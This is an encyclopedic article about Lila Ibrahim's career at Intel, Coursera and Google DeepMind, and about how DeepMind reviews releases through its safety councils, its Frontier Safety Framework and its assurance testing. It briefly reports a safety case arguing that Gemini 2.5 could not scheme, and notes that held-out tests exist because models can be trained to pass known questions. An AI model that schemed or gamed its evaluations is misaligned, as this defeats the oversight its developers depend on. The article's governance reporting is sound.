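# Lila Ibrahim and operational leadership at Google DeepMind

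## Ibrahim's career and the job of chief operating officer

Lila Ibrahim is an American engineer and technology executive. Since January 2026 she has been chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Her job is to prepare society for more capable AI. Before that, she was the lab's founding chief operating officer for nearly eight years, according to TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026). A chief operating officer (COO) runs an organisation's internal functions, such as finance, hiring and facilities, so that its chief executive can set direction. At DeepMind the role grew well beyond these functions and came to include co-chairing the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviews the lab's work.

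Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In April 2018 it was a research lab owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the three founders still led it, with Hassabis as chief executive. More than 700 people worked there, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind hires Lila Ibrahim as first chief operating officer* (2018), in four research labs and a satellite office in California. One division did pure research and the other looked for applications, particularly in health. In 2017 the company had also begun a large initiative on AI safety and ethics. It was best known for software that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, but Google also used its research to improve the speech of its voice assistant and cut power consumption in its data centres.

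### From chip design to online education

Ibrahim joined DeepMind after about 25 years in technology, none of them in AI. She studied electrical engineering at Purdue University in Indiana and, in her second year, became the first Purdue student to take a work placement at the chipmaker Intel, according to Purdue University's *Lila Ibrahim*. At Intel she learned assembly language, the low-level code that controls a processor, and worked on the chip that became the Pentium. She joined the company full time in 1993 and moved from design into technical marketing. She also worked for a time in Japan on DVD and USB, when both were new. From 1999 she ran the international version of Intel's forum for outside developers.

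In 2004 Ibrahim became chief of staff to Craig Barrett, who was Intel's chief executive and later its chairman. Three years after that she took over a product group for emerging markets, which she ran from China and which made technology for schools among other things. One of its projects, as Team4Tech's *Lila Ibrahim* describes it, put 400,000 computers into Portuguese classrooms and trained 30,000 teachers in a single year. (Team4Tech is an education charity that Ibrahim co-founded.)

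A later Fortune profile somewhat overstates Ibrahim's role at Intel. In *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, Royle (2026) writes that before leaving Intel in 2010 Ibrahim was "the chief of staff in charge of 85,000 people". A chief of staff works for the person in charge, and 85,000 was roughly Intel's entire workforce in those years. The dates are also off, since Purdue's career list has the chief of staff post ending in 2007. DeepMind's own announcement is a safer source. In *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*, Hassabis (2018) wrote only that Ibrahim had led the emerging markets group and had worked with Barrett as chief of staff.

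She then did the same job again for the investor John Doerr at Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm she joined in 2010. She was also a senior operating partner there, working on the firm's digital and green-technology investments. But she missed building things. "I'm an operator at heart", she told Rana el Kaliouby in Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, a podcast recorded in about autumn 2025.

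One of the firm's investments was Coursera, which offers university courses online. Ibrahim became its first president in August 2013, when by her recollection it had about 40 staff, and kept a role at Kleiner Perkins until 2015. As president and chief business officer, she built up Coursera's international markets and its dealings with companies and governments, work that moved to a separate business organisation in June 2016. As COO, she was responsible for recruitment, people operations, finance, IT and facilities, according to Purdue University's *Lila Ibrahim* (2019), a notice for a lecture she gave there. She left in November 2017. Of her earlier jobs, this was the closest to what DeepMind wanted, because she had run the internal operations of a young company while it grew quickly.

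### The appointment in 2018

Ibrahim says she had planned to take a year off after Coursera to work on her charity. Doerr, who sat on Alphabet's board, asked her to meet one entrepreneur, and she agreed as a favour. She had doubts about the job that followed, because she knew nothing about machine learning and it was in London, while she lived in California. She spent 50 hours in interviews before deciding that the role was right and that she was right for it. Royle gives the figure as more than 50 hours and dates the interviews to 2017. Both figures come from conversations with Ibrahim, though nobody seems to have disputed them.

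Hassabis announced Ibrahim's appointment on 11 April 2018, and she was due to start at the end of that month. He gave two reasons for creating the post. The first was the mixture of people at DeepMind, where machine learning researchers worked beside neuroscientists, physicists, roboticists and ethicists. Hassabis thought this called for an unusual kind of organisation, with the rigour and patience of a scientific institute and the pace of a start-up. The second was DeepMind's size, and he said Ibrahim would join him "to design, build and manage our next phase of growth".

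The duties he described did not include safety or ethics. He praised Ibrahim's commitment to social impact, and in her own statement she praised the team's "strong commitment to ethics and values", but neither of them presented oversight of the lab's research as part of the COO's work. Judging by the announcement, DeepMind hired Ibrahim to make a fast-growing company run properly.

It is hard to establish from the public record who ran DeepMind's operations before 2018. Hassabis called Ibrahim the "first ever" COO and named no one whose work she would take over. The only other leaders he mentioned were Legg and Suleyman, and Bloomberg's reporters named no head of operations either. A company of 700 people must have had somebody in charge of budgets, hiring and buildings. Most likely the founders and department heads divided the work among themselves. TIME and the current version of Team4Tech's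 *Lila Ibrahim* both use the phrase "founding COO", which can mislead because Ibrahim was the first person to hold the title but arrived when the company was more than seven years old.

### How the functions changed

DeepMind has not published a history of the COO's responsibilities. The closest substitute is the short biographies that conferences and other organisations have posted over the years. Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*, from 2025, carries a notice that speakers provide their own biographies and that the institute does not verify them. Constellation Research's *Lila Ibrahim* is in the first person. The rest probably have a similar origin, so these biographies are evidence of how Ibrahim and her colleagues chose to describe the job to a particular audience.

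Several also lack a date, but the lab's name helps place them before or after April 2023, when DeepMind became Google DeepMind. The Constellation text uses the old name, and World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* uses the new one. Purdue's longer profile reads like a citation for the distinguished alumni award that Ibrahim received in 2021.

| Approximate date | Source | The COO's functions |
|---|---|---|
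| 2021 | Purdue University | Technology and organisational infrastructure, including engineering and operations |
| Before April 2023 | Constellation Research | Engineering, virtual environments, programme management, operations; also groups that assess the effects of the lab's work |
| After April 2023 | World Economic Forum | Operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, people and culture |
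| 2025 | Milken Institute | Partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications, government relations |
| Autumn 2025 | Masters of Scale | Central operations, responsibility and frontier safety, external engagement |

The clearest change is that engineering dropped out of the job. In the early descriptions, the COO worked closely with research and had teams that built infrastructure for scientists, including the "virtual environments", simulated worlds in which researchers train and test AI systems. By 2025, much of the job was dealing with governments, partner organisations and the press. Ibrahim told el Kaliouby that the role had "evolved quite a lot" and that she now oversaw external engagement, along with central operations and all the work on responsibility and frontier safety (the study of severe risks from the most capable models).

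Each list is an unreliable guide to which departments Ibrahim ran. The Milken biography does not list operations as a department, yet Ibrahim told el Kaliouby at around the same time that she was responsible for all of the central operations. She was appearing on a Milken Institute panel about the regulation and repercussions of AI, whose audience was more interested in government relations than in facilities. The 2025 list may omit "people and culture" for a similar reason, or because Ibrahim had handed that department to someone else. The addition of the legal department is firmer evidence, since a biography is more likely to leave out a function than to invent one.

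According to the Constellation text, Ibrahim already oversaw "cross-functional groups", drawn from several departments, before the merger. These groups assessed the consequences of DeepMind's research and dealt with operational and strategic risk. The later biographies treat ethics as a separate function, on the same level as communications or policy. This arrangement allowed one executive to use a contract or a public position to act on an ethical objection. But the person who heard objections to a project was also responsible for the lab's relations with governments and the press, which is awkward when an objection is embarrassing.

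### The merger with Google Brain

On 20 April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team in its research division, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led the new unit until he stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a memo to staff, which the company published as *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he wrote that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required greater speed, better execution and simpler decisions.

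In the memo, Hassabis announced that Eli Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also chair a new scientific board to oversee the direction of research. Hassabis did not mention the COO. Ibrahim kept the title, and two months later TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) still described the role as business operations and growth, with a strong focus on building AI responsibly.

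The organisation around the job changed. DeepMind had been a research company that shared some of its results with Google. The merged lab was supposed to supply technology for Google's products, and Ibrahim called it "the engine room of Google in the AI era" in Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024). The same profile credits her with several internal initiatives to turn research into consumer applications, and with partnerships that brought AI education to schools. Before the merger she had written of developing "technological infrastructure for research". In 2025 she spoke of organising the lab to deliver both research and products to the market. The lab was also larger, with about 6,000 employees by 2025.

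The merger may also explain the missing engineering function, since the two organisations brought their own technical managers and a new product chief now sat on the leadership team. This is a guess, as neither Hassabis nor Ibrahim has explained it. The merger more clearly put strain on the COO's job. Hassabis presented speed as necessary for safe development, and did not discuss what would happen when a safety concern conflicted with a launch date. By 2025 Ibrahim was responsible for the operations that got products out and for the people who checked them, so both sides of any such conflict fell within her remit.

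### Outside posts on AI policy

While she was COO, Ibrahim also advised the British government as a member of the UK AI Council, an independent committee of experts from business, universities and the public sector that was separate from DeepMind's internal council. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, which announced the first members in May 2019, lists Suleyman as the member from DeepMind. Minutes of the AI Council (2020) show that he was still a member in March 2020, by then listed under Google. Ibrahim had joined by 11 March 2021, when minutes of the AI Council (2021) show her attending as a member. She remained a member until the last meeting, on 21 June 2023, for which minutes of the AI Council (2023) show she sent apologies.

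Members sat as individuals and did not formally represent their employers, according to the UK government's *AI Council*. Even so, first a co-founder of DeepMind and then its COO held a seat while the committee advised ministers on rules that would affect the company. The committee's subjects included defence, national security, data ethics, skills and regulation. In a closing notice, *AI Council* (2023), the government said this advice played a key role in the National AI Strategy and the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It credited the committee as a whole, and how much of the advice came from Ibrahim is unknown.

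A speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, also lists Ibrahim as a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, and of the advisory committee of the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, without dates for either. It uses the name Google DeepMind and lists her seat on the UK AI Council as current, so it dates from between April and June 2023 unless someone updated only part of it.

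## How DeepMind reviews releases: AlphaFold, Gemini and the Responsibility and Safety Council

While she was COO, Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. The council checks the lab's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on how it develops and uses AI. It also advises research and product teams on the lab's highest-impact work, according to *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated Google DeepMind web page that still lists Ibrahim as COO.

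The council was probably first called the Institutional Review Committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes that committee as meeting every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. It was meant to help teams "pioneer responsibly", DeepMind's phrase for weighing a technology's harms and benefits while building it. The later web page describes the council in nearly the same words and calls it "longstanding". The council was at work before the first Gemini model came out in December 2023, so the name most likely changed around the time of the merger with Google Brain. Google does not seem to have announced the change.

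Only the council's two co-chairs are publicly known. Google has not published a list of its members or said how it chooses them. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the council as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. The earlier committee had rotating members, including machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff.

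The standard that the council applies has also changed. In 2022 DeepMind had its own Operating Principles, which listed areas the lab would refuse to work in, including weapons and surveillance. Under Google's AI Principles, which it rewrote in early 2025, reviewers decide whether a project's likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" (*Responsible AI Progress Report*, 2025), which leaves more to their judgement.

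### Steps before a release

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google's language models, gives the fullest account of the process. When a model in development gains a new kind of capability, staff make an initial assessment of its ethics and safety. The council reviews this assessment and gives guidance while the developers can still change the model. The developers run their own safety tests throughout training.

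Once the developers have finished, a separate group runs what Google calls assurance evaluations. It uses questions the developers never see, because a team that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, even by accident. These tests cover child safety, other harmful content and unfair bias. Staff also test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For the models with the largest jumps in ability, Google pays outside groups to look for problems its own staff have missed. The assurance results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review.

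Google reviews products built on a model separately from the council's review of the model itself. Before it launched Gemini Advanced, a version of its chatbot, the company's AI Principles team assessed the product's risks, according to *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models.

Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, give two examples of the council's work. In the first, reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the lab had no good way to measure discriminatory bias across the two, so researchers adopted some existing tests and developed new ones. This is good evidence that reviews could lead to new safety work. In the second, the council met before the first Gemini release to learn about the assurance evaluations so that its members could interpret the results. This suggests that members relied heavily on the evaluation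 staff, who were independent of the model's developers but not of the company.

### Who makes the decision

Google has described the council's power over releases in different ways. *Imagen 3*, an August 2024 paper on its image generator, says the council reviews a model's performance "to make release decisions". The Gemini 2.5 report, published less than a year later, says the council "informs release decisions". In its February 2025 progress report, Google gave the launch decision to "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" but did not identify them. They may have been members of the council.

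Perhaps the council had the final say on an image generator but only advised on Gemini, which matters far more to Google's business. Or the wording of these documents may be imprecise. Evidence of what the council has done would settle the question, but Google has not published the council's minutes, its votes or any list of projects it refused or delayed. The 2022 post says that reviewers regularly suggested that research and applications "change or slow", but gives no example of a project they stopped.

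A second body, the AGI Safety Council, handles the most extreme risks that powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) might pose in the future. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Shane Legg, the lab's chief AGI scientist, leads the council, which works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. Ibrahim co-chaired the latter, which covered the whole range of the lab's work.

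Both councils had a role in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for severe risks, which it first published in May 2024. The Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff test models against lower "alert thresholds" to get some warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the lab draws up a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards.

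The February 2025 version of the Framework assigned approval of these plans to bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council, according to the passage reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Even this wording left Google free to choose which body would review a given plan. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically on how staff carried out the plans.

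The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), is vaguer. Under it, the lab releases a model that has reached a critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. According to its list of changes, the framework describes the internal governance structure, but the description is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews that names neither council.

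The Framework also allows reviewers to consider what other companies have released. Google reasons that if a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but it also means a careless competitor can make it easier for a Google model to pass review. If every company reasons this way, standards may fall across the industry.

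King, but not Ibrahim, co-wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that introduced the third version of the Framework. That version added a critical level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended the use of safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. The lab already required them before external launches of models that reached certain critical levels, and it now also required them before large internal deployments of models advanced enough to speed up AI research.

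### The AlphaFold release

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. In 2020, as DeepMind prepared to enter AlphaFold in CASP, a contest held every two years to test such predictions, the team realised that the system might solve the problem. They then had to decide how to share AlphaFold. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described this in September 2022, more than a year after the release.

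DeepMind's first worry was that somebody might use AlphaFold to cause harm, deliberately or by accident, perhaps in combination with other technologies. It lacked strong expertise in many of the relevant fields, so it consulted more than 30 outside experts in areas including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. They persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Future advances would need a fresh evaluation. Many of the experts also argued that free, widespread access would bring the greatest benefit.

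DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts it consulted convinced the team to keep them and to show clearly how reliable each part of a prediction was, so that scientists could judge when to trust it and when to use another method. The experts also warned that the release might widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded fields of research. In response, DeepMind partnered with groups working on neglected diseases.

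The Institutional Review Committee then endorsed a set of open releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open source code, then released a tool that let anyone enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure. It also built a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database began with human proteins and had grown to more than 200 million structures by the time of the post, when DeepMind said it knew of no misuse or harm related to AlphaFold.

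This is the best-documented review in the lab's history, and it seems to have been a good one. But it was a fairly easy case, since the benefits were large and the outside experts thought the added danger was small. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues record no objections within the committee and do not say whether it considered keeping the code private. They were also describing their own company's success. The case shows that review could improve a release, but not whether the committee could have blocked one the company badly wanted.

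The company's post is by Koray Kavukcuoglu, Pushmeet Kohli, Ibrahim, Dawn Bloxwich and Sasha Brown, in that order. Ibrahim was COO throughout the period, but her part in the decision is undocumented. The post does not attribute any particular decision to her or mention whether she belonged to the committee.

DeepMind followed a similar course with AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules. This time it consulted more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in virology, DNA synthesis and national security. An ethics and safety assessment estimated the likelihood and impact of each risk, and compared the model with resources scientists already had, such as a public database of protein structures. In its 2025 progress report, Google wrote that "a council of senior internal experts" then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback.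 This was almost certainly the Responsibility and Safety Council, though Google did not name it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's tests, limits and risks. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

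The promises in question were voluntary. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, trace them to three meetings:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, limitations and effects on society.
- After a G7 meeting in October 2023, it signed up to a code of conduct that included public reporting on what advanced systems can do and where people should not use them.
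- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises and also undertook to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks.

An unnamed Google spokesperson replied to Fortune on 2 April that the company had run both development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic commitments were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

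The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert had called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company published one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that this one would follow once the series was generally available. Google was in effect treating the early versions as less than full releases. This defence is weak because the White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, covered major public releases and made no exception for previews, and people were already using the model.

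A longer report followed in late June. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), an August article about a complaint over the delay, dates the report to "months after the full version was released". That looks like a mistake. Outside testers worked on a preview dated 6 May, and the final version came later, so the report came out less than two months after the final version. It came out about three months after the first release in March.

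The delay mattered because Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks, although it had not reached any critical capability level. In one set of tests, it solved 6 of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and began testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The outside testers never examined the final version, and their work on the May preview came too late to inform the March release.

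The report confirms that the council received the assurance results for the Gemini 2.5 models. It does not give the date of the council's review or specify whether it covered the March version, a later preview or only the final model. If the spokesperson was right, the tests came before the March release, and the council may well have seen the results in time. Google's documented failure was publishing late, not releasing an untested model.

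DeepMind researchers had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. Outside reviewers examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and compared it with the model card and the Framework. They found the documents ambiguous and could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to release the model or was only research.

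No public document connects Ibrahim with the timing of the card, so it is unknown whether she argued for earlier publication, agreed to the delay or had no say in it. She co-chaired the council that received the test results. Her job by then also seems to have covered communications and government relations, so the lab's answers to reporters and lawmakers may have come from her departments.

Google handled its next major model, Gemini 3, better. It published a report on severe risks when it launched the model. The Gemini 3 Pro card is dated 18 November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and commissioned assessments from independent firms, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The criticism may have had some effect, though Google has not said that it did.

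### The council since February 2026

The same progress report, published in February 2026, names Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum, which approves model releases", but does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council. This is Google's plainest statement about who approves its models. The forum could be the council under a new name, a smaller group drawn from it, or a replacement. King, still vice president for responsibility, co-signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the post that introduced the report. Ibrahim had moved to her new job the month before.

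Google also described an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI and has no stated role in approving releases. Its relationship to Legg's AGI Safety Council is unclear.

In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Google DeepMind a C overall. The lab ranked third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades are averages from a panel of seven experts. Google DeepMind received a C- for governance and accountability, but three of the four indicators behind that grade concern whistleblowing, so it is weak evidence about the council.

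In its index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the lab's executives. It recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. OpenAI's published rules allow a committee of its board to reverse a release decision. The institute is not a neutral observer, and its index takes into account whether companies have endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. But its complaint is hard to dispute, because Google has often changed its account of who decides in its own documents. Google DeepMind answered the institute's survey, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

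## Ibrahim's public statements on AI risk and military use

In 2022 Ibrahim wrote about the risk that AI might be biased or out of reach for poorer people. By 2026 she still had those concerns but was also discussing whether AI might wipe out humanity. Her advice on how to build AI hardly changed. Her known position on military use comes mainly from one answer she gave to staff in June 2024, and Google's later decisions have raised the question of whether that answer still holds.

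### The 2022 essay

In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim (2022) explained a phrase that DeepMind had adopted and that she said captured her own values. Much of the essay is about equity. She published it on 24 May, the same week she hosted a panel called "Equity Through Technology" at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

Her argument starts from a trip in 2000, when she took leave from Intel and spent two months at the orphanage in Lebanon where her father grew up. She installed 20 computers and taught students and teachers to use them. She came to see that millions of people would never have access to many of the products she was building, and that computers were leaving some places further behind even as they helped others. A product can work as intended and still widen inequality, so in her view its builders have to think about who will get it.

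Ibrahim thought this mattered especially for AI, which she called arguably the most impactful technology now in development. She expected it to help with climate change and disease. The harms she named were unequal access and amplified human biases, for instance in hiring and policing.

Most of her recommendations concern how a company should behave, such as giving staff room to talk openly about responsibility. She wrote that one of her first initiatives at DeepMind was to formalise a leadership group that advised on the risks and social impact of research. She gave it no name or objective until it had met several times, because she wanted members to speak candidly first. The group probably became the Responsibility and Safety Council. If so, Ibrahim took on oversight of research soon after she arrived, although Hassabis had not listed it among her duties.

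She also recommended continuous improvement, or *kaizen*, a Japanese term she had learned while working in Tokyo in the 1990s. Her example was Coursera, whose courses first had strict deadlines that put people off. When the company let students work entirely at their own pace, enrolment rose but fewer people finished. It settled on sessions that started several times a month, with suggested weekly goals. Coursera arrived at this partly by listening to its students, and Ibrahim likewise wanted DeepMind to consult outside experts and the people its technology affected.

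Kaizen works for mistakes that a company can notice and undo. Coursera, for example, got its timetable wrong twice and lost little. An AI system that caused a catastrophe might leave no chance to try again. Ibrahim did not discuss that kind of failure in the essay.

A commenter on an online forum made a related complaint in 2022, mostly through irony. The commenter noted that Ibrahim would be closely involved in funding safety research, overseeing large deployments and reacting to problems, and that she had "helpfully" written a post about what she thought AI safety was. The comment also mentioned her enthusiasm for DeepMind's funding of racial justice efforts. It implied that the executive who would have to deal with a dangerous AI system thought of safety as a matter of social fairness. That is a fair reading of the post, which does not mention losing control of AI. The post is weaker evidence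 of what Ibrahim believed, because it was a short piece about company culture and did refer in passing to technical safeguards.

### The extinction statement

A year later Ibrahim signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), including Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Ibrahim as COO of Google DeepMind, among "other notable figures" rather than AI scientists.

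The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people could sign it while disagreeing about all three. But signing it did mean ranking extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, which someone who didn't take the risk seriously would have had no reason to do.

Ibrahim said little about why she had signed. TNW published her emailed answers ten days after the statement came out, in an article that opened with the warning. None of the answers it quoted mentioned extinction. She wrote that "new and emerging risks", such as "bias, safety and inequality", deserved to be taken extremely seriously, and that the lab also wanted to maximise the benefits. Bias and inequality were the harms she had named in 2022. She may have meant "safety" to include extinction, but she did not say so.

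Ibrahim told TNW that DeepMind tested hypotheses and submitted its results to peer review because the route to advanced intelligence was still unclear. This defence of the scientific method was the closest she came to giving a reason for caution. Otherwise she described much the same practices as before, including a multidisciplinary review committee and advice from outsiders. She also pointed to the lab's Operating Principles, which ruled out autonomous weapons.

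### Interviews in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Ibrahim was describing AI risks as a continuum. She told el Kaliouby, in the podcast from Masters of Scale, that Google DeepMind put bias and misinformation at the near end, followed by misuse by people with bad intentions, with long-term questions about who controls AI and whose values it follows at the far end. She said the lab did social and technical research on all of them. In the 2022 essay, she had discussed only the near end.

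She also argued that responsibility "should never be a bolt-on". A company can release an AI model to millions of people in many countries at once, so testing just before release comes too late to be the only safeguard. As an example of starting early, she said the lab had published a report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants when it first demonstrated Astra, its research prototype of an assistant.

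Ibrahim favored broad participation in AI development and wanted companies to build AI with communities "so it happens with them and not to them". For LearnLM, Google's AI for education, the lab had consulted teachers and experts on learning. When it noticed that few people in Africa were using the AlphaFold database, it worked with researchers there to train others. These are good examples of consultation about how to make a product useful, but they are less informative about risk because nobody consulted seems to have had the power to refuse. The same is true of her remarks on the lab's internal review group, where she said staff discussed what could go right or wrong.

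Ibrahim returned to kaizen at the end of that discussion. She said the technology was not perfect and that when problems occurred, the question was how quickly the lab could adjust. She had just placed misinformation and losing control of an AI system on the same continuum, but adjusting quickly works well for the first and badly for the second. Earlier that year, on 20 June, she had also spoken at the London School of Economics, which advertised *Visions for the future with Lila Ibrahim* (2025) as a talk on AI's potential to transform the years ahead.

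In August 2026, when Ibrahim was in her new post, Fortune asked her about the odds of AI causing human extinction. "It's not zero", she replied, adding that anything more precise would be a guess. The interviewer's article, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026), compares her answer with the estimates of other well-known figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

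Ibrahim was just as unwilling to endorse optimistic forecasts, such as Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036. Her refusal to guess is consistent, and reasonable when experts disagree so widely. But "not zero" describes a one-in-a-million risk as well as a one-in-four risk, which would justify very different amounts of caution. Her signature on the 2023 statement is better evidence of how seriously she takes the danger.

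She explained more fully to Royle why people should discuss it. It would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", she said, because the pandemic had shown that people do not always see a catastrophe coming. She also said that "we" had not talked about risks properly when making investment decisions during the rise of the internet and then social media. She had spent several of those years at a venture capital firm, so this may have been partly self-criticism. She said two questions kept her up at night: whether the lab was doing everything it could to reduce the risks, and whether it was doing everything it could to maximise the opportunity. She had paired them in almost the same way in 2023.

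### The 2024 staff letter

Most of Ibrahim's statements on AI risk are too general for later events to contradict. Her statement about weapons was more specific, and she made it to employees who had reason to check it.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google broke this promise as it integrated DeepMind more closely into the company. It built the lab's technology into Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI to outside customers, and sold it to governments and militaries. TIME reported in April 2024 that these customers included Israel's Ministry of Defense, under a wider contract called Project Nimbus.

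Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter of protest dated 16 May 2024. They objected that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers went against the lab's mission and Google's AI Principles, and said the letter was not about any particular conflict. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether such organisations were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a new body to prevent future military use.

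At a staff meeting in June, Ibrahim answered when somebody asked the executives to respond. According to notes that TIME saw, she promised that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy. She also said she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, and that it was why she had joined and stayed. TIME published her answer that August as a paraphrase from the notes, so her exact words may have been different.

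Ibrahim's assurance included a promise about what DeepMind would not do in its own work and a description of the contract with Google Cloud's customers. The acceptable use policy forbade customers from using Google's products for violence that could cause death or injury. But Google employees had told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking the policy.

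Neither part addressed the letter's main complaint. The signatories were worried about general-purpose technology that DeepMind had built and Google Cloud had sold to a military. In that case, DeepMind would not have designed a weapon, and Google might never learn how the customer had used the technology. A complete answer would have been either that military customers could not have DeepMind's technology or that Google had decided to allow it. The second was closer to the truth, since Google's AI Principles did not prohibit sales to militaries.

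Google told TIME that Nimbus was for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud and not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The signatories had already seen a version of this defence and pointed out that Google did not deny that the technology enabled violence. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter said Google had met none of the signatories' demands.

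### The end of the weapons pledge

Ibrahim's promise to staff closely followed Google policy at the time. The 2018 AI Principles listed applications the company would not "design or deploy", including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, about eight months after she spoke. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced it with a commitment to human oversight, due diligence and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

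James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Hassabis gave the reasons in *Responsible AI*, a Google post published that day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They believed democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

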